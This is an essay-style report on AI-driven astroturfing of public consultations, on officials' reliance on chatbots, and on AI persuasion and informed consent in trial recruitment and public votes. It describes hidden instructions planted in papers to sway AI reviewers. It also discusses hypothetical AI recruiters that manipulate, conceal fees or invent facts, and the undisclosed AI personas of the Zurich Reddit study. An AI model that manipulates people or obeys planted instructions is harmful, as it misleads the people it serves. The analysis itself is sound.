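US agencies invite public comments on proposed rules, and some of those comments were fake years before ChatGPT. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The New York attorney general later found that about 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced about 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, many using real people's names without their consent. A college student had used a simple program to send 7.7 million comments against repeal under made-up names.

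The commission voted for repeal, but the fake comments probably did not affect the result. The commission's chairman had opposed the rule for years and had said that the substance of comments mattered more than their number. The comments showed that both sides of a dispute will fake public opinion if it is easy, and that they can do so without a language model.

Britain's health department had a similar experience in October 2023, when it consulted on youth vaping. University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that the department identified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as coming from bots. If officials had counted every response, 81.3 percent would have opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. The department excluded the suspect responses, and 79.6 percent of the rest supported restrictions. The ban went ahead.

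According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), the fake responses to the consultation contained only multiple-choice answers, and many came in rapid succession from a few internet addresses. The researchers could not check the department's method or identify the sender, and although newspapers blamed AI, the responses could have been produced without it. Crude automation is easy to catch, as is copied text. Davey's *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (2023) describes a campaign that academics detected because 26 percent of individual responses repeated its template, a repetition that a language model would have avoided by wording each response differently.

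### The Southern California air-quality vote

The clearest recent case of a mass email campaign before a close official vote comes from the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules, nearly two years in preparation, to shift sales of household heaters from gas to electric heat pumps. The rules would have set targets for heat pumps to make up 30 percent of sales by 2027 and 90 percent by 2036, and manufacturers would have paid a fee on each gas heater sold beyond the remaining share. The agency estimated that the rules would save $25 billion in health costs and about 2,500 lives, according to Takemura in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

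Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, though it usually gets fewer than ten comments on an agenda item. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5, and they would have passed if two of the seven had switched.

Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had generated the emails by hiring CiviClick, which advertises itself as "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules, though he has not said who paid for the campaign. In a sponsored article in a trade magazine, he said the emails "made a massive difference in turning the tide". He was promoting a service he had used, so his claim is not strong evidence that they did.

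The emails had already made the agency's staff suspicious. One thanked the executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written, and several that were supposedly from different people came from the same address. Staff contacted 172 of the apparent senders, and only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about it.

Three out of five is too small a sample to show what share of the letters was unauthorised. It is compatible with anything from about 15 to 95 percent, and people whose names had been misused may have been more likely to answer. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database. If so, only about 4 percent of them would have had to respond to produce 20,000 messages, which is possible without any forgery. The replies show that some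 letters were false, but not whether there were dozens of them or whether most were.

AI's role is equally uncertain. Clevinger denied using it in this campaign, though he confirmed that CiviClick offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. The agency examined language patterns and technical data but reached no definite conclusion. Government Technology reprinted the Los Angeles Times investigation that broke the story as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a headline that goes beyond what has been established.

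Whether the emails changed the result is also in doubt. People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Evan George, who watched the meeting, writes in Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* that many members cited concerned citizens when they explained their votes. He adds that one who voted no said some of his constituents were "ready to run him out of town". But members had other reasons for caution. Almost 40 local governments had opposed the rules, though Klink counted them as part of the same outreach effort. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any penalty on gas appliances, and many of the 250 or so people at the meeting worried about cost. The margin was two votes, so the emails or any of these other pressures could have decided the result.

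Klink's campaign also stopped a rule that would have spread a newer technology. AI lobbying could therefore slow innovation as well as speed it up, because the same service works for whoever pays and blocking a proposal is easier than passing one.

In March 2026, twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate an AI astroturf campaign (Sierra Club, *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, 2026). Takemura found that no formal investigation had begun by mid-March. California already barred lobbyists from creating a false appearance of public opinion. A new law, which passed without a vote against it, addresses such conduct by the companies that employ lobbyists (LegiScan, *CA AB1736*, 2026).

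### Who uses manufactured opinion, and for what

A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where regulators planned to phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that at least 85 letters urging more economic analysis came from a software company that uses AI and was working for the Bay Area Council, a business group. Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent the emails in their names. In spring 2026 the regulator's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 during the campaign, but the council did not say what the money was for.

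Most of the other cases also involve people trying to stop something. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes apparently fake feedback intended to block renewable energy. In North Carolina, however, CiviClick's emails supported a new gas pipeline, which is how a company seeking a permit would use the technology. The forgery came to light only because two county commissioners replied to what they thought were letters from constituents and learned that the constituents had not sent them.

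A campaign can also spread its message through real people. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, examined a burst of posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips from China. His article in the newsletter Model Republic, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026), found suspicious similarities between posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers. Two of the posts, one by a writer with 1.7 million followers, said that the bill interfered with the president's authority as commander in chief. The similarities hint at a common script but do not prove payment. An identity check would have found nothing wrong because the accounts belonged to real people.

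Fake accounts without an audience achieve much less. In June 2026 OpenAI described a China-linked group that used ChatGPT to write comments and draw comics against American data centres. OpenAI saw no sign that the group had shifted opinion. The group's position was popular, judging by how Americans voted on data centres five months later.

AI could also take over the routine work of a lobbying firm, which is mostly identifying the proposals that matter to a client and writing to the right person. John Nay (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*. He gave summaries of bills in Congress and companies' descriptions of their business to a version of GPT-3.5, and asked whether each bill was relevant to the company. If it was, the model drafted a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes. The model judged relevance correctly about 75 percent of the time, a modest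 improvement on the 71 percent it would have scored by always answering "not relevant." An earlier version had scored 52 percent.

Nay did not send the letters, so his test does not show whether they would have persuaded anyone. It is more useful as evidence about cost. Large firms already have staff who watch for relevant bills, so small firms that could never afford such staff may gain more from software. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so a current one would presumably do far better at the task.

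### Objections by the thousand

AI makes it easier to send large numbers of objections to the British planning system, which must consider every one. Down and Booth (2025) report in *AI-powered nimbyism could make planning system 'grind to a halt'* that Objector, the £45 service for residents, also writes speeches for them to give to planning committees and makes videos to influence councillors. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a Midlands case in which a single resident sent more than 500 emails against new homes, all apparently AI-written, including an error-filled 160-page report attacking the developer's 35-page transport statement. Peters reports in *Drowning in AI tide* that an AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to one application in Manchester.

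Longwall also describes someone objecting to a plan for 160 homes who mistakenly sent the council an entire ChatGPT conversation. After drafting the letter, the objector asked if there was anything to add, and ChatGPT suggested flood risk, heritage and community identity, none of which the objector had mentioned. An official who received only the finished letter would have taken these for local concerns.

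English planning officers are supposed to give an issue the same weight whether one person or a thousand people raise it, which protects their decisions from the kind of pressure that the Southern California board may have felt. But someone still has to read and record every submission, so a large number of letters can delay a decision even if those for and against cancel out.

Small increases in work can cause long delays in an office that is already busy. Suppose that cases arrive at random at a rate of *λ* per week, that an officer deals with them one at a time, and that each takes *s* weeks of work on average, with a lot of variation. The standard result for such a queue is that the average case spends

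$$\frac{s}{1-\lambda s}$$

weeks in the office. With 0.9 cases a week and one week of work each, the average case takes 10 weeks. If AI-written submissions add 5 percent to the work, it takes about 19 weeks. Ten percent less work than at the start would bring it down to under 5.

By the same arithmetic, a modest saving of officers' time could more than undo the damage, and the savings so far have been large. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports a British government trial in which AI cut the time needed to analyse responses to a planning consultation from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. A pilot with five more planning authorities found savings of around 90 percent. At that rate an authority could analyse ten times as many responses in the same time. These consultations concerned local plans, which set out where building may go. An individual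 application may need closer reading, particularly if someone later challenges the decision in court.

Not all officials have such tools, and long submissions can be as much of a problem as numerous ones. Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who hears appeals when public bodies refuse to release environmental records, stopped taking appeals by email in April 2026. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) quotes an official who warned that some appeals were so long that staff were "at risk of missing something". The office said it had no evidence of automated appeals, only of people using AI to write them. The €50 fee for each appeal may be why it had not received large numbers of appeals.

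No good measurement yet shows that AI has made planning decisions take longer overall. In eWeek, John Myers, a campaigner for more housing, predicted an era in which "one AI builds, and another blocks". Even if their effects cancel out, any added delay will usually help opponents of building.

### Officials' own AI advisers

A tool that summarises thousands of letters also affects what the official learns from them. Many officials now use AI for more than summaries. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) describes US congressional staff using chatbots to draft amendments, suggest hearing witnesses and write legislators' questions for them. The House of Representatives bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and roughly half were in use by August 2026. One representative's office filed an amendment to the annual defence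 bill with a summary that still contained the words "Claude responded". House rules forbid staff to let AI finalise legislation, but nobody the reporters asked knew of anyone being formally disciplined for breaking the AI rules.

Officials choose to consult a chatbot and can do so whenever a question comes up, whereas a lobbyist has to get a meeting, and officials know whom the lobbyist works for. Congress regulates the companies that supply these chatbots, though no one has shown that any of them has deliberately biased its chatbot's answers. Even without bias, suppliers make decisions for their users. For example, Copilot refuses requests from congressional staff to criticise a party or a politician, a sensible precaution that the staff cannot change.

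Applicants could try to influence the AI an official uses to review their applications. In 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions, in white or tiny text, telling AI reviewers to give a favourable verdict. A company could hide similar instructions in a permit application of several thousand pages. Discovery would embarrass the company and probably ruin its application, but an official who reads only a summary is unlikely to find them.

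Experiments have found that a biased assistant can change people's opinions without arguing with them. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested words as they typed and that the researchers had instructed to favour one side. They were more likely to take its side in the post, and their answers to a later survey shifted the same way. In a similar experiment, another team found that warning people about the bias did not reduce the effect.

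Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to an official's work in *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*. About 300 Democrats and Republicans each played a city mayor and divided spare money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They could discuss the choice with a chatbot that was liberal, conservative or neutral, without being told which. Those with a biased chatbot moved their budgets towards its politics, even when its politics opposed their own party's. People who said they knew more about AI moved their budgets somewhat less.

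The participants spent imaginary money and answered to nobody. A real mayor has advisers, a finance department and opponents who will read the budget, and each of them can catch a bad idea unless they have all consulted the same chatbot. Congress currently allows several competing chatbots, so a bias in any one of them would reach only some offices. A small regulator that buys one system for all its reviewers would lack that protection.

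## When persuasion invalidates one person's consent

A volunteer's signature lets a clinical trial go ahead only if it represents valid consent. If a recruiter obtains the signature by fraud, the paperwork looks complete but the trial still lacks the permission it needs. AI that obtained signatures without valid consent could seem to shorten the approval stage while actually skipping part of it. Almost everyone agrees that consent is valid when honest reasons persuade someone and invalid when threats of violence force them to agree. It is much harder to judge the method that worked best for AI in the experiments, which was to give people a large amount of mostly accurate information.

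### What valid consent requires

American research ethics rests largely on the Belmont Report, which a national commission issued in 1979 and the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) republishes as *Read the Belmont Report*. Among the abuses it describes is the Tuskegee study, in which researchers watched syphilis progress in poor Black men and kept an effective treatment from them long after it became available. The commission divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Mandava and Millum (2013), in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, add that the person must be capable of deciding and must express agreement, usually by signing. US regulations also let participants leave at any time. Together these sources give five main conditions:

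- *Competence.* The person can understand the choice and make it. For an adult with severe dementia, a legal representative may have to decide.
- *Disclosure.* The researchers tell her whatever they have good reason to think could settle her decision.
- *Understanding.* She knows what she is agreeing to. Handing her a form is not enough if she can't follow it.
- *Voluntariness.* Nobody else controls her decision.
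- *Freedom to withdraw.* She can leave the study later without any penalty.

These conditions protect her right to decide, whether or not she decides well. One defence of democracy is that many voters together judge better than a single ruler, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that this doesn't carry over to a doctor's office, where there is no crowd of voters. The Belmont Report instead bases consent on respect for people as agents with their own goals. So a recruiter who deceives a volunteer cannot excuse the deception by showing that the trial was good for her.

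The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with human subjects (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019), allows researchers to seek consent only in circumstances that "minimize the possibility of coercion or undue influence". Coercion is a threat of harm. Undue influence is usually an excessive reward, but HHS's *Informed Consent FAQs* give subtler examples, such as patients who feel obliged to join a study because their own doctor is running it. The FAQs also treat the first approach to a volunteer, even an advertisement, as the start of the consent process, so an AI recruiter's opening message would be part of that process.

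The Belmont commission thought it impossible to state precisely where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins, and the guidance leaves that judgement to ethics committees.

### What counts as manipulation

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp proposed a scale of influence in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), which they wrote with Nancy King. At one end is persuasion, meaning influence through appeals to reason, which leaves the decision under the person's control. At the other end is coercion, which takes that control away. Manipulation covers the other ways of deliberately influencing someone, some of which are much more controlling than others. Mild manipulation leaves consent valid, but strongly controlling manipulation does not. Mandava and Millum object that Faden and Beauchamp give no test for telling the two kinds apart.

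Mandava and Millum base their own test on coercion. They suggest that a threat controls someone's decision when it leaves no reasonable alternative, as when a cashier hands money to an armed robber. A chatbot rarely puts anyone in that position, because people can close the window. Mandava and Millum conclude that manipulation invalidates consent to research only when it deceives, because a deceived volunteer lacks the information or understanding that consent requires. Other manipulation wrongs people but leaves their consent valid. Their example is a doctor struggling to recruit for a blood-pressure trial. A colleague tells him to make patients wait outside his office and then ask them in his white coat, because people dislike refusing doctors. They judge this unethical, but a patient who understood the trial and could have refused would still have given valid consent.

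Philosophers also disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) groups most of the answers into three accounts.

On the first account, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Hypnosis would be a clear case if it worked as it does in films. But most victims of manipulation still think, so many defenders of this account look for hidden influence instead. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, argue that manipulation undermines autonomy because it subverts a person's power to decide. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they define online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. But nagging and guilt trips are seldom hidden, and most people would call them manipulative. A reply, *Autonomy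 and online manipulation*, adds that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who says that a technology reduces autonomy needs evidence that it does.

The trickery account holds that a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or too much attention to something unimportant. Iago manipulates Othello this way by making him suspect his wife. Nagging is a problem for this account too, because it need not trick anybody.

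The pressure account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an example from Faden, Beauchamp and King, a physician makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to keep the relationship pleasant. The account explains nagging well but does not cover quiet deception. Most philosophers who defend it claim only that some manipulation works by pressure.

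AI makes all three harder to apply because it is unclear whether software intends anything. Noggle observes that an algorithm that selects whatever influences people most, as some of the *Levers* chatbots did with their replies, could easily settle on tactics that we would call manipulative in a human. Some philosophers would call this manipulation only in a loose sense, but Michael Klenk's definition fits such a system well. He defines manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons. The question matters less for the validity of consent, because a volunteer's misunderstanding of the risks is the same whether or not anyone intended it.

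### Five ways to recruit one volunteer

Suppose that a company is testing a vaccine by infecting healthy people on purpose. This is a human challenge trial, which needs far fewer participants than a trial that waits for people to catch the disease by chance. British researchers deliberately infected healthy young adults with the coronavirus in 2021. An AI recruiter invites Nadia, who is healthy, to join the vaccine trial. She would get no medical benefit from the infection, and although she could leave the study afterwards, she could not undo it. The recruiter might behave in any of five ways before she signs:

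- *Honest answers.* It answers her questions truthfully, including those about risk.
- *One-sided facts.* It sends her dozens of true facts, nearly all of them reasons to join.
- *Bereavement.* It has learned that the disease recently killed her brother, and it builds its appeal around him.
- *Hidden commission.* It does not mention that the firm operating it earns a fee for each person who enrols.
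- *Invented fact.* It tells her that nobody in such a trial has ever needed hospital treatment, which is untrue.

The table applies each account to Nadia's case, using the hidden-influence version of the bypassing account. None of these philosophers discussed her exact situation, so the verdicts are inferences from their definitions.

| What the AI does | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Pressure | Her consent, by Mandava and Millum's test |
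|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Valid |
| One-sided facts | Manipulation if she can't tell that it is selecting | Manipulation if it aims to leave her with a false overall picture | Not manipulation, unless it wears her down | Invalid if it conceals something that could have settled her decision |
| Bereavement | Manipulation if she doesn't know why it chose this appeal | Manipulation if it stirs up misplaced guilt or hope | Manipulation if it makes refusing painful | Valid, though it may wrong her |
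| Hidden commission | Manipulation, because its motive is hidden | Manipulation if she takes it for a neutral adviser | Not manipulation | Invalid if the fee could have settled her decision |
| Invented fact | Manipulation, because she can't see that it is false | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Invalid if the fact is relevant to her decision |

Honest answers are acceptable on every account, even if they change Nadia's mind. A rule against persuading volunteers would therefore forbid too much, because it would stop a doctor from telling a patient with a rare disease that a trial is her best option, even when that is true. *Changing patient preferences toward better trial recruitment* (Al, Hey and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of women who had attended a meeting about a breast cancer prevention trial. Those whose physician advised them to join were 13 times as likely to join as those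 whose physician advised against it. Some of that difference probably arose because doctors recommended the trial to the women it suited.

Mandava and Millum consider this kind of trust a legitimate shortcut when the adviser deserves it. Doctors have a duty to act in their patients' interests, and they can lose their licences if they don't. An AI recruiter has no such duty to Nadia. If its developers trained it to maximise enrolment, it will give honest answers only as long as they help it enrol people, and on Klenk's definition it may be manipulating her even if everything it tells her is true.

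### Why one-sided facts are the hardest case

The one-sided recruiter matters most in practice because it resembles the chatbots that did best in experiments. Its effect on Nadia depends on what she assumes about how it chose its facts. Suppose that 30 facts bear on her decision, 15 for joining and 15 against, and that she hears 12 of them, all in favour. If someone had drawn the 12 at random, the chance of this would be

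$$\frac{\binom{15}{12}}{\binom{30}{12}} = \frac{455}{86{,}493{,}225} \approx \frac{1}{190{,}000}$$

If Nadia took the 12 facts for a fair sample, she would reasonably conclude that nearly everything favours joining the trial. But an AI recruiter that reports only good points could give her the same list however many bad points the trial has, so she can learn almost nothing from it about the balance of good and bad. The facts are all true and her reasoning from them would be correct, but she would be wrong about how the AI selected them.

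The accounts differ most here. If bypassing reason means switching it off, nothing has gone wrong, because Nadia is thinking hard. If it means hidden influence, the answer depends on whether she can tell that the messages are selected. A shopper who knows that an advertisement mentions only the good points can allow for that, but someone who believes she is talking to a neutral "study assistant" cannot. On the trickery account, the flood can manipulate her even if every sentence is true, because it draws her attention away from what matters most. On the pressure account, there is little wrong unless the messages continue after she has asked for time to think.

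One defence of the recruiter is that all communication is selective. A surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and somebody has to decide what goes at the top of a form. Noggle answers a similar defence of framing with the example of a crowded train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse a man who uses the crush to push a rival for a job out of the door. A better defence is that one-sided argument is fair when somebody argues the other side, as in a courtroom. Usually nobody does this when people are recruited for clinical trials, so the defence usually fails there.

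The consent form may not solve the problem either. The Common Rule requires the form to describe foreseeable risks, so Nadia should at some point read about them, but an hour of enthusiastic conversation may already have convinced her that they are minor. The regulation partly addresses this. Consent must begin with a concise presentation of the main reasons for and against joining, and the information as a whole must not "merely provide lists of isolated facts". A recruiter that buries the reasons against joining would break this rule even if it mentioned them all somewhere.

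The Belmont commission warned that presenting information in a rapid, disorganised way, with too little time to consider it, can damage a person's ability to choose. AI's lead over champion debaters depended on its speed. Limiting how quickly a recruiter may supply claims would therefore improve understanding and remove much of AI's advantage over a human recruiter.

Nadia's consent is in serious doubt if, after the conversation, she cannot state the main reasons against joining. The Belmont Report already suggests oral or written tests of comprehension for some studies, and a test would catch this failure. It would less reliably show whether she gives those reasons the right weight. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three used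 the same accurate facts, but one appealed to values that favoured cutting the budget, another appealed to values that favoured raising it, and the third was neutral. Compared with people who talked to the neutral chatbot, people who talked to the other two moved toward their chatbot's values. Some moved the opposite way, including more than half of the liberals who talked to the chatbot that favoured higher spending. The study covered only one topic and excluded 178 other recruits, many of whom had dropped out, but it suggests that people can know the same facts and reach different conclusions because of how a chatbot presented them.

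### Whether recruiters may use true facts to sway people

Researchers already use persuasion techniques to recruit for trials. Al and colleagues describe a trial of a programme to help pregnant women stop smoking. Its website warned that women who did not enrol might "miss out on 8 free counseling sessions", because people respond more strongly to losses than to equivalent gains. An advertisement mentioned that over 2,000 future mothers had already visited the site. These techniques and similar ones nearly tripled enrolment.

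Al and colleagues think that such methods can be acceptable. They argue that valid consent cannot require pure deliberation, because nobody decides that way. They propose that ethics committees at first presume an influence acceptable if it is comparable to uncontroversial ones in daily life, such as an advertisement that appeals to what others are doing. They also want researchers to declare these techniques to the committee, which they seldom do now. Recruiting too few volunteers is also an ethical problem, because a trial that fails has exposed its participants to burdens for little or no benefit to anyone. Of 151 trials in a British journal series, 56 recruited less than 80 percent of their target.

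Merz (2023), in *A response to Al et al. Trials 2023;24:233*, objects that using persuasive techniques to recruit research participants assumes that joining is the right choice. Someone who started from the need to protect people from research risks could equally argue for techniques that discourage them from joining. He rejects both, and hopes that research ethics will not sink to the "ethics" of the marketplace. He says about 30 percent of people approached refuse across many kinds of research, and he worries when researchers report few refusals or none. His figure suggests that a sudden fall in refusals after approaches by an AI recruiter, with no change in the study, would be a warning sign that calls for an explanation.

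The daily-life standard also fits AI badly. Leaflets that appeal to loss aversion are common in daily life and easy to ignore, but until recently it was rare to have a patient, well-informed conversation that adapted to every objection. If companies make such conversations routine, the standard will loosen without anyone deciding that it should. Persuasion that is tolerable in recruiting women for free counselling also may not be tolerable in recruiting Nadia to be infected, which carries more risk and offers her no medical benefit.

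### Bereavement, hidden fees and invented facts

Nadia's grief might give her a good reason to join. If she wants to spare other families what hers went through, an appeal that mentions her brother helps her act on something she cares about. On the trickery account, the appeal would be manipulative if it suggested that she owed this to him, or that volunteering would make up for not having saved him. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition fits a different wrong, that the AI searched for her weak point without telling her. Burtell and Woodside's *Artificial Influence* (2023) notes that users of the companion chatbot Replika quickly came to share intimate details with it, and that someone else could use such trust to persuade them. If a companion chatbot became a recruiter, it would know about Nadia's brother because she had told it.

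Mandava and Millum would probably class the guilt-inducing version as motivational manipulation, which makes someone act on a desire she would reject on reflection. On their view she has still consented, because she knows what she is agreeing to and can refuse. An ethics committee could reasonably be stricter. The Belmont Report says that normally acceptable inducements may become undue influence when the person is especially vulnerable.

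Al and colleagues mention a test from the philosopher John Christman that suits this case. A decision is a person's own if she would not reject it after thinking critically about how she reached it. Researchers could apply the test by telling Nadia how the AI chose its appeal and asking her again a few weeks later. The delay itself would help, because the effect of a single conversation fades. In most trials, a volunteer who regrets joining can leave, but Nadia needs the delay more because withdrawing would help her much less after she is infected.

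The hidden commission raises the question of whether a fact about the recruiter can matter as much as a fact about the trial. Al and colleagues want researchers to avoid finder's fees, which reward doctors for recruiting patients, and note that international guidelines require disclosure of unavoidable conflicts of interest. The Common Rule does not list recruiters' fees among the items to disclose, but it separately requires disclosure of whatever a reasonable person would want to know before deciding.

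Tom Dougherty offers a stricter test in *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013). He argues that deceiving someone about a deal-breaker invalidates their consent, and that a deal-breaker is anything that would have made the person refuse, however trivial it seems to others. He was writing about sex, but the reasoning carries over. Suppose Nadia refuses on principle to deal with anyone on commission, while most people would not mind. Her consent may be valid under Mandava and Millum's test, because the researchers had no good reason to expect the fee to settle her decision. Under Dougherty's test, it is invalid if the AI misled her about the fee. A company that recruited 10,000 people this way would have valid consent from some of them but could not tell which. It can easily avoid the problem by telling everyone about the fee.

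Inventing a fact is the clearest wrong. If Nadia would have refused had she known that some volunteers needed hospital treatment, her consent is invalid on both tests. The accounts differ only on whether and why this is manipulation. Under a strict version of the bypassing account, it is not manipulation, because she reasons well from a false premise.

A chatbot can make a false claim that neither its developer nor the trial's sponsor wanted. On common definitions deception requires intent, so perhaps nobody deceived Nadia, but she still lacks the understanding that consent requires. A recruiter that starts with true facts can also go on to make false claims. At the 30 percent inaccuracy estimated for the most persuasive *Levers* settings, a conversation with 37 claims, as many as the debaters' AI opponent typically made, would contain about 11 inaccurate ones. A company that rewards its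 recruiter for the number of facts it gives should therefore expect some invented ones, and the fact that it didn't ask for them is no excuse.

### When AI improves consent

The same abilities could also improve consent. The Belmont commission wanted researchers to adapt their explanations to each person's capacities, which takes time that staff often lack. In 2024 Rohaid Ali and colleagues used GPT-4 to simplify surgical consent forms from 15 American academic medical centres. The reading level fell from that of a first-year college student to that of an eighth-grader, about the American average, and medical and legal reviewers confirmed that the forms remained adequate. The researchers did not test whether patients understood their operations better.

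Chatbots can also answer questions, which a form cannot. Ziang Xiao and colleagues (2023) compared an AI chatbot with an ordinary consent form for an online study. People who used the chatbot read the consent information better and felt more in control. This is a modest result from a low-risk setting, but it addresses a serious weakness of online research, where participants usually click through a long form with nobody to ask.

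The fullest argument for going further is *Consent-GPT*, which Jemima Allen and colleagues published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2023. Hospitals often leave some of the consent conversation before surgery to junior doctors, who may be short of time and know little about the operation. The article describes a hypothetical AI that explains the procedure and answers the patient's questions for as long as she likes. It concludes that in at least some situations the benefits could far outweigh those of current practice. The worries include confident errors, privacy, patients who click through without thinking, and confusion over who is responsible if the explanation is wrong. The proposal compares AI with the tired junior doctor most patients would get, rather than with an ideal consultant.

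Surgery is normally meant to benefit the patient, while a trial is mainly meant to benefit other people, but a hospital may still have a financial interest in operating, just as a sponsor has one in filling its trial. Much depends on what developers reward the AI for. An AI trained to raise patients' scores on a test of understanding and one trained to raise enrolment could start from the same model and sound equally friendly. Merz expects that helping people choose by their own values may increase or decrease recruitment. If a consent chatbot raises enrolment without improving understanding, a committee has reason to treat it as a recruitment tool.

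### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The researchers in one well-known study of AI persuasion did not ask participants for consent. Members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members at the time, post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there through accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people. One account posed as a rape survivor, another as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

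The researchers tailored some replies by having a second AI infer the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. In their instructions, they falsely told the AI that the users had given informed consent. They told the forum's moderators only after collecting their data, and the moderators told the members on 26 April 2025. A draft paper reported that the AI comments had changed minds at three to six times the rate of human ones.

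The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They said that telling people would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it. A university ethics committee had called the plan exceptionally challenging and advised them to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review. It declined to block publication, but the researchers then decided not to publish. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment deeply wrong, both morally and legally, and said the company would make formal legal demands.

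The Common Rule does not bind a Swiss university, but it gives a useful standard for when a committee may waive consent. The research must involve no more than minimal risk and be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must also explain the study to participants afterwards.

The researchers' best argument is that getting consent was impractical, because people who know they are in an experiment may respond differently, and evidence from ordinary life is scarce. But less intrusive designs existed. Kalla's eight-week trial later tested hidden persuasion on people who had enrolled in a study but had not been told about the persuasion. The forum's moderators pointed out that OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness using the forum's past discussions, without posting anything to its members.

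The claim of minimal risk is weaker. An invented account of rape might distress a rape survivor who read it, and someone might follow advice from a fake trauma counsellor. The deception also affected members' rights, because the forum's rules gave them reason to believe they were arguing with people.

These members had invited others to change their minds, so the persuasion alone did not wrong them. They had agreed to argue with strangers, some of whom would be wrong or dishonest, but not to let researchers profile them and record the effect on them. By Dougherty's test, a member who would never have debated a machine had not agreed even to the conversation. No member could refuse to take part or withdraw, because none knew about the study.

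## Whether a public won over by AI campaigns has consented

Public approval differs from individual consent because it also binds the people who said no. A person who refuses to join a trial stays out of it, but a laboratory can be built near a resident who voted against it if most of her neighbours voted for it. Public approval therefore needs *legitimacy*, the quality that gives a collective decision moral authority over those who disagree with it. The vote count alone does not establish why the losing side should accept the result.

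Suppose a town with 10,000 voters must decide whether to allow a high-security biological laboratory, where researchers will study germs that may have no treatment. The institute that wants to build it sends AI canvassers, which talk to someone in each of the town's 5,000 households. The town then votes 5,200 to 4,800 in favour. This example assumes a far higher response rate than one midterm campaign achieved, with replies from only 1.7 percent of the voters it texted, but it shows what would be at stake if the persuasion worked.

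*Political Legitimacy* (2010), Fabienne Peter's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. For the sociologist Max Weber, a government was legitimate if people believed it was. Most philosophers mean that its power is actually justified, whatever people believe. A persuasive enough AI could also convince the 4,800 losers that the vote was fair, which would make the decision legitimate in Weber's sense without settling whether it was justified.

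### Why a vote binds the people who lost it

John Locke's classic answer, from 1690, is that each member of a political community agrees, by joining it, to accept what the majority decides, so the losers have already consented to the rule that defeated them. Few people have expressly agreed to this, but Locke thought that living under a government could count as tacit consent. David Hume objected in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that almost all governments began in conquest or usurpation. He compared inferring consent from residence to saying that a man carried aboard a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority because he does not jump into the sea. Leaving a town is easier than leaving a ship at sea, but a resident who wants to move away from the laboratory may find that its arrival has lowered the price of her house.

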